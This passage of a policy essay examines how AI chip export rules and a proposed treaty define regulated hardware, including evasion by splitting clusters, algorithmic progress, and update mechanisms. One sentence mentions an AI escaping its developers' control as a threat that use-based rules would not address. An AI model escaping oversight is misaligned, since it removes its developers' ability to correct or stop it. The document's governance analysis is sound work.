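The memory limit fixes a weakness of US law. If only arithmetic performance counted, a buyer could keep 106 H20s without registering them, but the memory limit lowers that number to 13. The draft does not limit memory bandwidth, because Scher and colleagues consider operations per second more important. As a result, someone could keep 26 unregistered Groq 3s, which together read memory as fast as about 1,200 H100s. The 26 chips hold only 13 gigabytes, so they would be of little use for training large models, but they could run a small model extremely fast.

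The definition of a cluster is strong in principle but much harder to enforce. The 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B over the internet would count as one cluster because they worked together, even though their links were slow. But ten separate groups of 16 H100s, with chips costing $5 million in total, could perform 10^24 operations in about ten weeks if the slow links between them didn't reduce efficiency. Each group would be legal by itself, so inspectors would have to discover that they were cooperating. The memory limit makes this kind of evasion harder, since each group could hold a full training copy of a model only slightly larger than Covenant-72B, which was also trained over the internet.

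Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. A limit of 16 therefore gives inspectors the right to act on small sites but no reliable way to find them.

The proposal is most vulnerable to better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit would have to drop from 16 to about 5 after one year, and to the equivalent of one RTX 5090 after 3.3 years, to provide the same protection. At the newer estimate of a factor of six per year, it would reach that level after two years.

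For this reason, the treaty would also restrict research into more capable AI. Approved training runs could use only methods on a list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of illegal research. The number 16 could last for many years if these restrictions worked, even as chips improved, because an H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of computing power. If the restrictions failed, the number would become outdated whichever chip measure the treaty used.

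### Keeping a definition up to date

Regulators can schedule regular reviews of the definition. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends this as an early warning, but concedes that US agencies often treat review requirements as a formality. Reviews are more useful if the law specifies what officials must examine and publish. Some hardware limits have lasted only a year or two, so a review every five years would be too infrequent.

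Lawmakers can also let an agency change the numbers itself. Agencies can change export rules faster than ordinary US regulations, because export rules are exempt from public consultation and the usual 30-day wait before taking effect, according to the notice in the Federal Register. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day", but the rule covering the A800 and H800 came about a year after the first one.

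A treaty would probably change more slowly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could revise the definitions, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. A country that had built many chips just outside the definition would have a reason to use its veto.

Regulators can combine tests with "or", so that a chip counts if it meets any of them. For example, a chip could count if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 or read separate memory at 3 trillion bytes per second or more. This would have covered the H20 from the start without covering any more gaming cards. Joining tests with "and" lets a chip escape regulation by failing just one of them, as happened with the link-speed test of 2022.

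Every test added with "or" also wrongly covers some harmless chips. If four tests each covered a different 5% of harmless chips, together they would cover 20%. This is acceptable if meeting a test only requires the company to notify officials, but much less so if it blocks a sale. Regulators could therefore use a broad set of tests for notification and a narrower set for licences.

Expiry dates force officials to either renew a limit or let it lapse. They work best for rules that mainly risk covering too much, such as limits that ordinary laptops will soon reach. They are dangerous in a treaty, because the restrictions would end if negotiations stalled, even if the threat remained, and a country that wanted them to end would only have to delay. A safer version would keep the old limit in force after a missed deadline and require the responsible officials to explain the delay.

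A statement of purpose can help courts interpret unclear cases, such as an analog chip under a rule written for digital ones. It helps exporters less, because they need to know whether a chip requires a licence before they ship it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* finds little empirical evidence on how well such statements work.

None of these remedies closes every gap. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that legal systems' methods for dealing with loopholes work but are "leaky and slow". It says they will probably become more so if AI speeds up the legal system.

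### Uncertainty and political pressure

Companies object that frequent changes make it hard to plan. A chip takes years to design, and a new limit can remove its market before it goes on sale. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, is one example. The US government issued the rule in January 2025, announced in May that it wouldn't enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure which parts still applied. The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026, two months before the deadline for public comments.

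Hasty changes also lead to mistakes. In February 2025 the government had to correct the licence table for entry 3A090 (Federal Register, 2025). The table applied one requirement to the whole entry except the part on the most powerful chips, which the requirement should have covered. Another section already stated the rule correctly, so the error probably did little harm, but it shows how hard the text had become to maintain.

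More detailed rules can reduce uncertainty, but they may need more frequent updates. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed a clause covering any other item on the control list that reached the same performance, and instead named the affected products in nine separate entries. This made it easier for exporters to find their products, but officials would have to add another entry for a kind of product they had not foreseen.

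Political pressure is a more serious objection to flexible rules, because whoever can update a definition can also weaken it. The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy on the H200 even though the chip's capabilities had not changed. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules on remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes this as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

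A definition works better if officials keep a chip's technical rating separate from the decision about who may buy it. A laboratory could measure each chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and performance on AI tests by fixed methods, and publish the results. Ministers could still change the limit, since elected governments are entitled to change policy and experts can be wrong about what a chip makes possible. But because the chip's published results would stay the same, everyone would see that ministers had changed the policy.

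### If chips can no longer be told apart

Some critics already want regulators to rely less on computing power. In *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) call it a flawed proxy for AI risk, partly because a small model can do harm in a sensitive setting. They discuss laws on AI models, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, but their argument would also apply to chip rules if ordinary hardware could do dangerous work.

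Governments would then need tools that don't depend on finding the hardware. They could regulate how hospitals and banks use AI, require developers to protect their models from theft, or make companies liable for harm. They could also prepare for misuse by fixing software flaws faster and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Many of these measures are useful even if AI chips stay easy to recognise, and they don't require inspecting people's own computers.

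Scher and colleagues reply that defence may not be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may remain much cheaper to carry out than to prevent. Even where defence eventually wins, as it may in cybersecurity, attackers could get capable AI before defenders secure every important system. Rules on use are also little help against an AI that escapes its developers' control.

They nevertheless agree that chip rules would fail if consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try. They therefore propose stopping the research before that happens. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. This would intrude on science much more than registering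 data centres would, and it would have to last as long as the danger did.

If separability were lost for one purpose, chip rules could still serve some others. If gaming cards could reproduce today's best models, limiting data-centre chips could no longer keep those models' abilities out of reach. But governments could still use mandatory reports of large data centres to learn where developers were likely to train stronger models or run thousands of copies at once.
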